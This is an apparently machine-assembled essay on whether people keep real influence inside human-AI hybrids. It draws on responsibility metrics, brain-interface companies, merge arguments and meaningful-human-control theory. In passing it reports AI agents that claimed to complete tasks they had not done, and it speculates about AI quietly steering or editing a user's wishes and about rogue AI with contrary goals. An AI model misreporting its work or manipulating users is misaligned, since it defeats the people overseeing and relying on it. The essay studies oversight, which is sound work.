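# Would people keep real influence inside human-AI hybrids as the machine part grows?

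## What a human-AI hybrid is and how to measure a person's influence in it

A human-AI hybrid is a person and an AI system joined so closely that other people treat their output as one decision or product. Some technologists propose such hybrids as a way to stay in control of AI that outperforms its makers. They reason that if people cannot supervise such an AI from outside, they might join with it through a brain implant or very close teamwork. The proposal works only if the person keeps shaping what the hybrid does. However, the machine part could grow until almost nothing depends on the person, even though the person is still attached.

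Small versions of the problem already occur at work. Several large American health systems have an AI model draft replies to patients' messages. A doctor or nurse sends the draft, edits it or starts afresh, and the patient gets one reply from one clinician. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers three early pilots with GPT-4, a 2023 model, in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In one of those pilots, use later rose to 35.8%, but only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that use was low and nearly all drafts needed edits, so clinicians were still writing the replies.

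*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that programmers using its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take a step but reject 39% of its plans for a whole job. We can't tell much about the programmers' influence from the 97% alone, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. To know whether a person who approves things matters, we have to ask what would have happened without them.

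### Three degrees of coupling

The closest coupling is a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads brain activity to control a machine, stimulates the brain, or does both. Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes one that records from the brain through flexible electrode threads and uses software to turn the recordings into commands. In November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, a late-stage test, open to people with the paralysing disease ALS. More than 30 people had taken part in the company's work by then, but the implant remains investigational, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The trial concerns control of digital devices by people with paralysis, which is a much smaller step than an implant through which an AI takes part in someone's thinking.

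A looser and far more common hybrid is one person working with one assistant, such as the clinician with the draft or the "centaur" in chess, a human player and a program playing as one side. Everything passes through the person's eyes, ears and fingers, but the person can see most of what the machine produces.

The loosest hybrid is one person directing many AI agents. The person sets a task, the agents work for hours, and the person looks at the result. Anthropic reports that research agents at the vehicle company Nuro run overnight and return finished code changes for review by morning. The reviewer sees a small fraction of the steps that produced those changes.

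A closer connection to an AI doesn't necessarily give a person more influence. Someone with an implant might have every signal recorded and still change very little, while someone who meets with a hundred agents once a day may set the goals for all of them.

### Influence, added value and authority

Causal influence means how far the outcome would differ if the person had chosen differently. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021), which takes climate action as its case, formally defines it as the difference between the highest and lowest likelihood of the outcome across the strategies open to someone at a decision point. If a clinician's refusal cuts the chance that a letter goes out from 100% to 0%, the clinician's influence over sending it is 1. If the system would send a near-identical letter anyway, their influence is close to 0. The result depends heavily on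 which strategies are compared. A clinician with two hundred drafts and ten minutes could rewrite any one of them, but not all, so the comparison should cover only choices that the person has the time, information and skill to make.

Added value is how much better the hybrid serves the person's own aims than the machine would alone, and it can be negative. Authority is the recognised power to set the goal, approve, veto or stop, regardless of how much skill the person adds.

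A person can have one of these without the others. Suppose a receptionist mistypes a dose in the record from which the AI drafts its reply. The receptionist had causal influence because the reply changed, but the change made it worse, and nobody had given the receptionist any say over it. Now suppose a clinic puts a nurse's name under replies that the nurse cannot alter. The nurse has neither influence nor authority, but the name may still do some good. In a small urology study by Robinson and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues include, replies labelled as human scored higher for empathy than replies labelled as a chatbot's. The study had only five volunteers, so the evidence is thin, but it shows how a person's mere presence could add value.

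Regulators worry about people who have authority without the other two. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, describes a hiring manager whose software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice reads the green applications and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* counts those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. The test is whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect. The person must also have the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it", and this manager may well have had all three on paper.

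The case comes from a March 31, 2026 report on the ICO's dealings with more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of those employers thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO found evidence that the tools were making the decisions in practice. The ICO also holds that the people who configure the scoring do not provide meaningful involvement, because they do their work long before any particular candidate applies. This standard makes sense for a law that protects individual candidates, but it is too strict for judging who steers a hybrid, because whoever chooses what the software rewards influences every later decision, including the ones nobody reads.

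People can also have influence and add value with no authority at all. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) compared groups of people, groups of AI agents and mixed groups on a creative task. The AI agents did better in mixed groups than in all-AI groups, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, while people did about equally well in mixed and all-human groups. On the paper's interpretation, the human contributions served mainly as a signal that led the agents toward more promising ideas. That is a real contribution, but someone who hopes to stay in control of AI presumably wants to do more than improve its results.

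Biologists call an organ vestigial when it survives after losing most of its function. The human part of a hybrid is vestigial when it is still present but has almost no causal influence, added value or usable authority. In the same job, the hiring manager is close to vestigial for the red candidates but plays a full part in decisions about the green ones.

### Putting a number on the human share

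Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, wanted a way to check promises that a human would stay "in the loop" of automated weapons. Their 2018 paper, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, starts from an observer who sees everything the machine does and tries to predict the final outcome. Douer and Meyer attribute whatever the observer cannot predict to the person, so if the observer can always predict the outcome, the person contributed nothing of their own.

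The unit for this is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. An outcome with probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p bits: 1 bit for an even chance, about 4.3 bits for a chance of one in twenty. Entropy, written H, is the average surprise over all the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, because one can usually guess it, and a two-headed coin has 0. Conditional entropy, H(outcome | machine), is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows the machine's part. The human share is the ratio of the two:

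share = H(outcome | machine) / H(outcome)

It runs from 0, where the machine's part fixes the outcome, to 1, where the outcome is independent of the machine.

In a hypothetical example, an AI sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine, and each label is equally likely, so H(outcome) is 1 bit. A nurse makes the final decision and reverses the AI's label in 5% of cases, picked at random. For an observer who knows the AI's label, the remaining uncertainty is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.07, or about 0.29 bits, so the nurse's share is 0.29. If the nurse reverses only 1% of labels, the share is about 0.08. Both shares are much larger than the fraction of labels reversed, because a rare reversal carries a lot of information.

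The nurse in this example acts at random, knows nothing and helps nobody, yet still has more than a quarter of the influence over the decision. The table adds a few other habits, assuming that the AI alone sorts 90% of messages correctly and errs equally often in both directions.

| What the nurse does | Human share | Messages sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every label | 0 | 90% |
| Reverses 1% at random | 0.08 | 89.2% |
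| Reverses 5% at random | 0.29 | 86% |
| Reverses 5%, always where the AI is wrong | 0.29 | 95% |
| Ignores the AI and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Reverses every label | 0 | 10% |

An expert who catches half of the AI's mistakes gets the same score as a meddler who makes the result worse. A nurse who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score. A nurse who reverses all of the AI's labels changes every decision but scores zero, because the AI's label still predicts the outcome perfectly.

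Douer and Meyer's main calculations assume a rational person who knows how good the machine is and departs from it only for a reason. Under that assumption, the share does reflect useful knowledge. They also warn that people who have little to contribute may start "interfering more than necessary".

Douer and Meyer (2019) observed this in their own laboratory experiment, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, in which 60 students played factory inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle whose length hinted at whether an item was defective, along with a red or green light from an automatic classifier, and then accepted or rejected the item. The experimenters controlled how well anyone could judge from the rectangle alone. They measured skill as sensitivity, the gap between the average readings for good and defective items in standard deviations.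 Sensitivity was 1.0 for the weaker students, enough to judge about 69% of items correctly at the best threshold, and 2.3 for the better classifier, enough for 87%.

With that classifier, the weaker students should have had a share of 12%, but they took 46%. The pair reached a sensitivity of 2.0, below the classifier's 2.3, so the students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this mainly to the students overrating their own judgment. Students whose sensitivity matched the classifier's 2.3 also took more than the ideal share, at 60%, but their pair reached 2.6, better than either member alone. The shares alone don't show that the first group made the result worse and the second improved it.

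The ideal values are more relevant to what happens as machines improve. In the 2018 model, when person and machine want the same things, a rational person's share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is very close to 0 beyond three times. The person in the model always has the final word, but on these assumptions that authority does not protect the share, because a rational person gives it up voluntarily.

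The one important exception is that a person should rely less on a machine, however sensitive it is, if its designers weigh the possible errors very differently from the person. With a machine three times as sensitive, the human share in the model rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when the two sides' decision thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. A person who has little to add about the facts may still have a great deal to add about the aims those facts should serve. This is also why the definition of added value refers to the person's own aims.

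Other measures fix some of these defects. The one in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) doesn't count the machine's own randomness as human input. It calculates the finished text's surprisal, or how improbable the text is under the language model, without the person's input. The score is the fraction of that surprisal that the input removes. Text that the model polished from a person's own draft scores high, while text written from only a title scores low. Three annotators compared 1,500 pairs of texts whose scores were well apart, and about 96% of the comparisons agreed with the measure. The measure still doesn't account for quality, so a person's page of nonsense would score very high if the model kept it faithfully.

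The original measure of responsibility for decisions gives only an average. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds measures for a single past event. The original measure also assumes that the statistical behavior of the person, the machine and their surroundings does not change over time, which is a poor fit for a machine that is improving. Saad and Meyer's *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* extends the approach to decisions during which conditions change.

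A share of this kind can't be used as a measure of authority. Suppose a person approves 9,999 actions and correctly stops the ten-thousandth, which would have been a disaster. With two equally likely outcomes, a reversal rate of one in ten thousand gives a share of only roughly 0.0015, yet that one veto may be the whole reason for having a person there. The person may also have stopped paying attention by then because of automation complacency, the habit of checking a machine less carefully because it is usually right. A low share is a reason to look at what the person can still stop and whether the rare interventions are good ones.

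Advocates of merging hope that a direct link to the brain would keep people in control. One of them is Musk, who, according to Vance in *The Merge*, thinks that humans and machines will become one. Advocates of partnership expect people to keep a part in the work and the final say without such a link. On the third view, decline, the human part shrinks until it is vestigial, however the person and the machine are connected. The three views differ on how much information a person can pass to and from a machine, whether human skill still adds anything, whether people keep checking the machine's work, whose intention the hybrid carries out, and whether a hybrid with a slow human step can compete.

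## The case for merging: a link to the brain would keep people in control

Musk started Neuralink in 2016 with more in mind than helping people with paralysis. The fullest account of his reasons is Tim Urban's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a long essay that Urban published on his blog, Wait But Why, in April 2017 after talking to Musk and Neuralink's engineers. Medical implants are only the early stage of the plan that Urban describes. The later stage is a "whole-brain interface" for healthy people, which would connect the brain to a personal AI on remote computers so smoothly that using the AI would feel like thinking. Musk calls the outcome symbiosis, and his argument for it has five steps:

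1. AI will become far more intelligent than people.
2. It is dangerous mainly because it will be separate from people and may have goals of its own.
3. Phones and computers already extend the human mind, but people can send information to them only very slowly.
4. A much faster link would make AI a further layer of a person's own mind.
5. Human will would then steer the AI, much as the older, emotional parts of the brain steer the more capable cortex.

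### Why Musk wants a faster link

In 2015 Musk told Urban that people shouldn't build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Two years later he said that his warnings had clearly had no impact, so he would have to help develop AI in a good way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also predicts in his 2017 post *The Merge* that people will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first. Merging is therefore a fallback plan that appeals most to people who have given up on stopping or slowing the technology. Anyone who thinks governments could still do that has less reason to accept a brain implant. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the author likewise suspects that society will "roll the dice" for now, and doubts that people can keep their grasp on the world without a faster fusion of human and machine.

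Musk thinks people could lose control if a small group monopolised the most powerful AI or if the AI went rogue. To prevent a monopoly, he wants an AI extension to be available to everyone who wants one, so that billions of people each hold a little of the power. He argues that a lone Superman with Hitler's personality would be a problem, but much less of one if everybody came from Superman's planet. To reduce the risk of rogue AI, he wants people to be closely linked to it, because he expects an AI to be more likely to turn on people the more separate it is from them. He asked Urban how anyone could ensure that separate and vastly more intelligent systems did not have goals contrary to human interests. He said anyone who stayed unmerged would be left behind, "effectively useless or like a pet", and added that life as a house cat would be one of the good outcomes.

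Only the remedy for rogue AI needs a brain implant, so the case for the implant has to rest on that threat. Giving billions of people their own AI to use through a keyboard would also spread power.

Musk's most persuasive argument is that people with phones and laptops are already cyborgs. He points out that one person with a laptop can outcalculate a skyscraper full of people with calculators, and that people who leave their phones at home feel as if they had lost a limb. In his view, it makes little difference which side of the skull the device is on. Slow output holds people back. They take in pictures and sound quickly but reply by tapping, and Musk complains that they have gone backwards, from typing with ten fingers to typing with two thumbs. Language also loses detail. Someone who pictures a bouquet of flowers would need a great many words to describe it even approximately. Musk thinks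 a direct link could improve on this by "many orders of magnitude".

He then argues that if the link is too slow, people will lose control. "The AI is just going to go by itself", he says, because it can't wait for the person. This is plausible, and the programmers whose agents work overnight already see a mild form of it. Suppose an AI takes ten thousand steps while its user types one sentence. The user can't have chosen most of those steps, even if they are formally in charge. A faster link would let them choose more often, at least up to the speed at which a person can form a preference, which may be the real limit.

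Urban raised this difficulty himself, telling Musk that even with a whole-brain interface, a computer would still think vastly faster than a person. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct", and asked why anyone would go in another direction. His answer is a fair defence of trying, but it is much weaker than the claim that a link would keep people in control. If the connection becomes a hundred times faster while the AI becomes a thousand times faster, the person ends up further behind.

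Musk also relies on the AI feeling like part of its user. When it solved a problem, the user would supposedly think "I got it", not "my AI got it". Urban found this hard to grasp. He kept picturing a voice in his head, and although the idea made sense to him one evening, he lost it the next day while explaining it to a friend. Whether an attached AI would really be part of the self is a separate dispute, but the feeling alone would not show who was in control. It might even make control harder, since someone who experiences the machine's answer as their own idea has no obvious moment to stop and check it.

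### The emotional brain and the cortex

Musk expects the person to stay in charge mainly because of an analogy. He told Urban that an AI tightly joined to the brain would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. The limbic system is a group of structures deep in the brain that deal with emotion, fear and appetite. The cortex is the thin outer sheet that handles language, reasoning and planning.

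Hunger illustrates his point. A hungry person uses much of their intelligence to meet a simple demand. They remember which shops are open, compare prices, drive across town and follow a recipe. The limbic system could do none of this, but it helped set the aim. The person feels only that they want dinner, not that a stupid part of their brain is ordering a clever part about. So the more intelligent part of a system need not end up setting its goals, and critics of merging who assume otherwise need a better argument.

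Urban's account of the brain's anatomy draws on the neurologist Paul MacLean, who pictured the brain as three layers that evolved one after another. Neuroscientists have largely abandoned that history, but Musk's analogy depends only on the weaker and much safer claim that comparatively simple circuits shape what a person wants.

The problem is why the cortex goes along. Neurons deep in the midbrain release dopamine when something turns out better than expected, which strengthens the connections that led to the good result. Pain and disappointment have the opposite effect. The cortex learns its skills under this reward system, which it did not design. Evolution wired the two together over hundreds of millions of years, and they survive or die together because the cortex can't move to a body with different appetites.

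The limbic system can steer the cortex through a low-bandwidth connection. A message as short as "I'm hungry" can determine how a person spends a whole afternoon. This works because the cortex is built to give the limbic system's signals priority. If it weren't, a higher-bandwidth connection would achieve little.

An AI gets its aims from the company that trains it, before any user connects to it. If the training has made it care about what its user wants, even a slow connection gives the user a lot of control. Picking one plan out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits, and that choice may determine what the AI does for the next month. If the training has failed, a fast connection tells the AI in detail what the user wants but gives it no reason to act on it. Under the analogy, the outcome depends on whether developers can build an AI that serves its user, which is the problem Musk hoped to avoid by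 merging.

Defenders of the link can answer that 10 bits are enough only when someone has already drawn up a good list of plans. People's aims are hard to spell out, and typed instructions leave most of them out. An AI that could detect a person's hesitation or dislike as it arose would have far more to learn from. This seems right, and may be the best reason for wanting a fast link. The argument also fits Douer and Meyer's finding that people keep a larger share of a decision when their priorities differ from those built into the machine. But the benefit depends on the AI already trying to find out what people want.

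Control within the brain is not very reliable either. Urban calls gaining control over the limbic system the definition of maturity and "the core human struggle". His example is a person eating a ninth sweet in a row because their appetites evolved when food was scarce and the planning part of their brain fails to override them. Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist whom Urban interviewed, would like a brain interface to let people enjoy the experience of eating cake while their bodies take in something healthier.

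This may be good for the person, but people in Musk's hybrid would be in the position of the limbic system. The cleverer part of the brain gives the limbic system the feeling of success without the thing the feeling was for. An AI could do the same to its user and leave them perfectly content.

The machine would also have better tools for this than the cortex has. People can resist or trick their hunger, but they can't rewire it by thinking. A whole-brain interface would be able to stimulate any part of the brain, and Urban says one possible use is turning down sugar cravings on a schedule. He also warns that a hacker could change how someone votes without their knowing. Musk's assurance that no thought would leave the brain unless its owner willed it covers only signals going out. Signals going in matter at least as much for control, because a person whose wishes the machine can edit may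 still technically be steering, but toward goals the machine has set.

### What Altman and Kurzweil hope for

Altman argues for merging because he thinks two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He would prefer a single team whose members all care about each other's well-being. His case doesn't depend on output speed, since he allows that the merge could mean electrodes in the brain or simply that people become "really close friends with a chatbot". He considers a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he describes is for humanity to serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

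Altman and Musk both think that the merge began with phones. Musk says phones give their owners superpowers, while Altman says that phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. Altman reports that he became "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made a real effort to fight it. If these are the early years of the merge, his account implies that much of the influence runs from the machine to the person.

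That doesn't refute Altman, since he wants a merge to prevent a war between species and says little about who would be in control afterwards. But his hope depends on the team members caring about one another, and merging alone wouldn't make them care. People who share a company, a country or a marriage still fight over what to do. Altman says people need to work out what a successful merge looks like, but he doesn't say what would make one succeed.

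Ray Kurzweil, an AI researcher and futurist at Google, has predicted a merger for decades and is the least worried about its result. In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he forecasts that microscopic devices will connect the human cortex to the cloud during the 2030s, letting people add computing power to their brains as they now rent it for a website. His earlier book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts that by the end of this century the non-biological portion of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided human brain.

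On those figures, the biological brain would contribute almost nothing to most of the hybrid's thinking. Kurzweil doesn't regard this as a loss, because he counts the non-biological portion as human too. He believes that the drive to go beyond their limits is what makes people human, and that a mind that grows beyond its biological brain is following that drive. He still held this view in September 2026, when he said at an event that the whole point of humans is to reach new frontiers and "expand who we are". He also described smartphones as a barrier that slows people's access to AI (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

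If Kurzweil is right about what counts as the person, then measuring the biological share is a mistake, a little like asking how much of a decision came from someone's left hemisphere. But he is offering people a successor they can think of as themselves, while Musk is offering a way to keep control they would otherwise lose. People who want their present aims to keep governing what happens would need to know whether the added part grew out of those aims or came ready-made from a supplier, and they can't tell that from its size.

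### What Neuralink and Merge Labs are building

People with Neuralink's implant use it to do things that illness or injury had stopped them from doing. Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in 2016, became the first person to receive it on January 28, 2024. Before the operation, he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. Vance describes how a robot sewed the implant's threads into Arbaugh's motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, letting him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. In 2025 Neuralink reported that Bradford Smith, its first participant with ALS, could type and communicate using only brain signals. The implant gives people another way to act, though, as Silverman notes, it does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

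Vance describes Arbaugh as having AI "fused right into his brain", but the software in his system only turns intended movements into cursor movements. When he plays chess on his laptop, he chooses the moves himself. His influence over the screen has grown enormously, which is a real achievement, but most people already have that much influence with a mouse. His case can't show whether a person could steer a system that plans better than they do. To find out, researchers would have to give people an AI that outperforms them, have some direct it through an implant and others through a keyboard, and compare how well each group got what it wanted.

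Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists current studies that aim to help people with quadriplegia control a computer or robotic arm and to decode words for people with severe speech impairments. An upcoming trial, which follows an earlier implant in a blind cat, will try to restore some vision. None of the listed studies aims to merge people with AI. That wider ambition comes from Musk, and it is behind schedule. In 2017 he estimated that healthy people would be able to use the technology in about eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well it worked in patients. That meant 2025 to 2027, and the company's newly approved trial is still for people with ALS. The novelist Ramez Naam, who writes about brain interfaces, told Urban that it might take 50 years before people began to get implants for reasons other than disability, and so far his estimate looks more accurate.

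The delay matters because Musk's plan depends on timing. He told Urban that superintelligence should not get too far ahead of a merged brain-computer interface. His example of alarming progress at the time was AlphaGo, which could only play the board game Go. AI has advanced much further since then than the implant, which still controls a cursor.

Altman now has a company in the field too. Merge Labs launched publicly on January 15, 2026 with $252 million from investors, according to Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, published by Core Memory, reports that the backers include OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital and the video game executive Gabe Newell. An unnamed source quoted in *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman's brain computer interface startup Merge Labs* said that OpenAI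 invested the most and that the deal valued the company at $850 million. Altman is a co-founder in a personal capacity, so he runs OpenAI and also has a stake in a company that would connect people to AI.

Merge Labs hopes to reach far more of the brain than Neuralink does, and without putting anything into brain tissue. Its launch post, quoted in TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman*, proposes to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to reach deep areas with ultrasound. The idea has some merit. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from Aleph, another company working on ultrasound, estimates that even a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, which is enough to control a cursor but not to read thoughts spread over the whole organ. In June 2026, Aleph produced a detailed image of the blood vessels in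 a living person's brain through the intact skull. But blood flow follows the firing of neurons only indirectly and with a delay, and mapping the vessels is still far from reading what someone wants.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* reports that Merge Labs has raised more money than any other American brain-computer interface company except Neuralink, but is still in early research. Built In's *Merge Labs* page lists 32 employees and advertises jobs growing neurons in culture and handling the paperwork for animal experiments. Subsense, which Kurzweil now advises, is no further along. It wants people to inhale magnetically controlled nanoparticles through the nose and wear a cap that reads and stimulates their neurons. Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed in September was a non-working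 mock-up.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that AI in a brain interface would "interpret intent, adapt to individuals, and operate reliably with limited and noisy signals". This matters for control because an AI working from such signals has to fill in what the person did not clearly send. As it gets better at this, the person needs to transmit less, and more of the resulting instruction is the machine's guess about what they meant.

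## The case for partnership: people keep a part in the work and the final say

The idea of a partnership between people and machines dates from when computers filled rooms. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had turned to computing, hoped in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that people and computers would come to depend on each other in a similar way to the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp's larvae can't eat without the tree. Musk also uses the word "symbiosis" for his plan, but Licklider's version needed only better memory, programming languages and equipment for input and output.

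### What Licklider wanted to hand over

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He plotted graphs for hours, then saw the relations as soon as the graphs were finished. Once, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had used the same measure, so he spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, then learned what he wanted to know in a few seconds.

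Licklider also noticed that he chose what to work on largely by how much clerical labour it would take. This is a good argument for partnership. If a machine did the plotting, he would do far less of the work but have more say over its direction, because he could choose questions for their interest.

In the partnership he proposed, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle rare situations that nobody had programmed the machine for. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. It could also do some diagnosis and pattern recognition, but it would have a "clearly secondary status" in those tasks.

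Machines have since taken over much of the human side of this list. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) describes scientific work in which AI proposes hypotheses, points out anomalies and suggests experiments. Licklider had allowed for this. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative in intellectual history.

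He had already seen a possible outcome in some large control systems of the 1950s, where the operators mainly did whatever engineers had failed to automate. He thought they were there "more to help than to be helped". People in that position lose a little more of their job each time the machine improves.

### Keeping skill and keeping authority

People who favour partnership often treat two separate claims as one. The first is that people will go on adding skill because their strengths differ from the machine's. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, makes a version of this claim when he says that a good process can beat greater strength. The second is that people will keep authority even if they add no skill. Patients can refuse an operation without knowing any surgery, owners can dismiss an executive who understands the business better than they do, and voters can remove a government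 full of experts.

The skill claim depends on how far ahead the machine is and on whether the person and the machine make different mistakes. Different mistakes help only if someone can tell whether to believe the person or the machine in a given case. In Douer and Meyer's model, a rational person defers almost entirely to a far more sensitive machine with the same aims.

A large gap in ability weakens the authority claim less. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), a reply to critics, the philosopher Thomas Christiano explains why this is so for voters. People disagree about justice and the common good, and limited experience biases everyone's judgment, so he argues that any test for picking out the most competent voters would itself be partisan. The people it excluded would have good reason to think that their interests counted for less. His argument concerns equality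 among citizens, so it can't settle how people should stand toward machines. It does show that someone can be worse at a decision and still have a good claim to take part in it, though having a good claim to authority doesn't guarantee being able to use it.

### Tracking and tracing

The fullest account of what using the final say would take comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners had agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person might only press a button whenever a light comes on. Even a person whose actions really affect the outcome lacks meaningful control if they misunderstand what the machine can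 do. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

A system satisfies tracking if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the system would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An AI might likewise do what its user wants for a reason that has nothing to do with the user, and the user would find out only when circumstances changed.

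Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think that only the commanders answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets both requirements, even though the group as a whole has the necessary knowledge and accepts the responsibility.

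Neither condition requires anyone to be as good at the task as the machine or to approve each step, which makes the account useful to defenders of the authority claim. However, the system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators. A hybrid could therefore be under meaningful human control while the person inside it controls nothing, so anyone asking about that person's influence has to check whether the system tracks that person's reasons.

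*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows how the two conditions work. The leader of a research group puts an AI agent in charge of her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and schedules or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Over one week, it has a good reason for every meeting it declines, such as a full calendar or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the agent declines a disproportionate number of their requests for supervision. The leader cares about teaching and would be dismayed if she saw the pattern.

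The agent tracks her immediate reasons, because it would have accepted a meeting if the slot had been free and the topic important. To find out whether it also tracks her commitment to teaching, she could ask whether the week would have gone differently if she had cared nothing about her students. If not, that commitment has no influence on the hybrid, however sincerely she holds it, and she could approve each refusal without noticing.

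Tracing would require her to know that the agent tends to put late requests last, and to accept that neglected students may complain to her. If only the company that built the agent knows how the agent behaves, and only she feels a duty to the students, tracing fails as it did with the weapon.

How much the group leader must understand about the agent is debatable. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the two conditions to research and argues that tracing fails if a person cannot understand how a system's behavior unfolds. Few users of a large AI model could pass that test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only an understanding of the system's capabilities and effects, which seems more reasonable for the group leader, since managers direct employees without knowing how their brains work. But she would then rely on what the agent has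 done before, which is a poor guide after an update or in an unfamiliar situation.

Baum and colleagues suggest that she control the agent mainly before and after it acts. She would write down what it is for, what it may not do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must ask her. She would then review whole weeks of its decisions and revise the instructions. One line about students would probably fix the problem. The authority claim is most convincing here, because that line would change what happens to a dozen people, even though the agent may write better letters than she does and know her calendar better.

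Overseeing an agent this way is also a lot of work. Baum and colleagues concede that the written instructions and regular reviews could become "oversight theatre", and that a person without enough time or support will fail at the job. They also cite a test of working agents, some of which reported completing tasks that they had not completed. A leader who reviewed only the agent's reports would miss this. For high-risk systems, Baum and colleagues would rather postpone the use of an agent than weaken the requirements.

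They also hold that the leader must answer for harm within her role even when she is not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. The students then have someone who owes them an explanation, but the leader has no more control than before. An organisation could employ a person only to answer for a machine, especially where the law requires human oversight.

### Which reasons for taking part would last

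Fourati and colleagues give three reasons for people to take part even once AI is highly capable. Only the first depends on what AI can't do.

The first reason for partnership is technical. AI makes mistakes that people can correct, and people have abilities that it lacks. An AI can design a promising recipe, for instance, but it needs a person to taste it. Fourati and colleagues don't rely on this reason in the long run, because later machines may acquire the missing ability or get an equally good result without it. If machines became better at everything, including noticing their own errors, this reason would no longer hold, and neither would the skill claim.

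The second argument for partnership is that taking part can be valuable in itself. Students work through proofs to learn, and physicians authorise treatments because they are responsible for them. Better machines would not remove these reasons as long as people still cared about them. But a student's proof need not affect anyone else, so people could do plenty of this kind of work while losing influence over everything that mattered.

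A physician who must sign an AI's draft orders has authority over them, but the effect of that authority depends on whether the physician would ever refuse to sign. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes clinical assistants that look up a patient's record, draft orders and wait for a clinician to sign. It also cites studies in which users of decision-support software ignored its output or accepted too much of it, which left gaps in oversight even when the software was reasonably accurate.

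Fourati and colleagues put most weight on their third ground, which they call emergence. People often don't know what they want until they have seen some possibilities. Someone asks an AI for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at several and realises that they would prefer a quiet neighbourhood café. The pictures may have been excellent, but the standard for judging them has changed. In the paper's notation, G is the target, meaning whatever counts as success, and H is the history of drafts, comparisons and reactions up to round t:

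G(t+1) = Φ(H(t))

The function Φ computes the next target from that history, so the first request alone may not be enough to predict where the person will end up.

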